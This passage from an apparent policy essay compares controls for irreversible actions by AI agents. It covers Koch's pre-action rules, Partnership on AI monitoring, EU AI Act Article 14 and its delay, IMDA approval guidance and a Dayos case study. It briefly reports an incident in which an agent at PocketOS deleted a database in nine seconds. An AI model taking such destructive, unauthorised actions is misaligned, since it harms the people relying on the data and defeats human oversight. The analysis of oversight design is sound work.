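The probabilities are illustrative, and 0.25 may be optimistic. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs and found no response that removed the error completely, although their sample excluded runs that recovered. They also cite results for a coding agent based on GPT-4, now an old model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference.

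### What official guidance asks for

Koch argues that enforcing a rule before an action makes most sense when mistakes are hard to undo, software can obtain the necessary facts in advance, and the rule is precise. In Koch's purchasing example, "order only from approved vendors" meets all three conditions. "Rank suppliers fairly" is too open to interpretation, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

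These conditions can conflict. Telling a supplier that it has lost a contract may be irreversible, but no precise rule can determine whether the decision was fair. Koch would send ambiguous or high-impact decisions like this to a person. Koch has not tested the method on real agents or estimated whether a particular check is worth its cost.

Official and institutional guidance also treats irreversible actions as a reason for stronger controls, but differs on where to put them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, asks for controls before actions, during execution and across steps. Its September 2025 report focuses on automated monitoring that can stop an agent or alert a person as a problem develops. How reliable the monitoring must be depends on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and how much the agent's design allows it to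 do.

The report's examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. The list is a sensible starting point, but it classifies actions by type, so it doesn't account for backups.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, places oversight mainly during operation. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says people must be able to oversee such a system in use, with measures proportionate to its risks, autonomy and context. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires that the overseer be able to override or reverse the system's output and stop the system in a safe state.

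A person may not be able to use these powers in time to prevent an irreversible effect. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so someone with a stop button would have had little chance to press it. Stopping is more useful if the harness holds messages and payments until the end of the task, because none have gone out when the person intervenes. Article 14 does require a check before action in one case, remote biometric identification. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration.

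Article 14 does not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules that were due to take effect that August. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first group includes stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside both groups.

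Singapore's framework has the most direct advice about irreversible actions. IMDA recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes payments. If the reviewer can't be reached, the system should refuse the action. IMDA also prefers rules built into the software over instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. To detect careless approval, it suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an action.

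Requiring approval for every message would often cost more than it saves. Suppose one routine email in 1,000 causes an irreversible $200 loss. The expected loss is 20 cents per email, so an approval that takes 50 cents' worth of someone's time isn't worthwhile even if the reviewer catches every mistake. If an announcement has the same error rate but a mistake would cause a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $1,000, and a careful review would cost much less. IMDA allows for this distinction by letting organisations choose their own checkpoints and suggesting that users could set a spending threshold for approval.

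One of IMDA's case studies shows how an organisation can vary its controls by risk. Dayos, an enterprise software company, scored each type of request to its internal IT agent by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether human review was practical.

| Share of requests | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts after the user confirms, with a biweekly audit of a sample |
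| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | An engineer approves each fix |
| 10% | Changes to live software, security and permissions | The agent takes no part |

Dayos treats everything in the first row as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to the payroll files, an administrator can withdraw the permission, but the person may already have read everyone's salary. The user who asked for the access has no reason to object, and an audit that checks only a sample of requests may miss this one.
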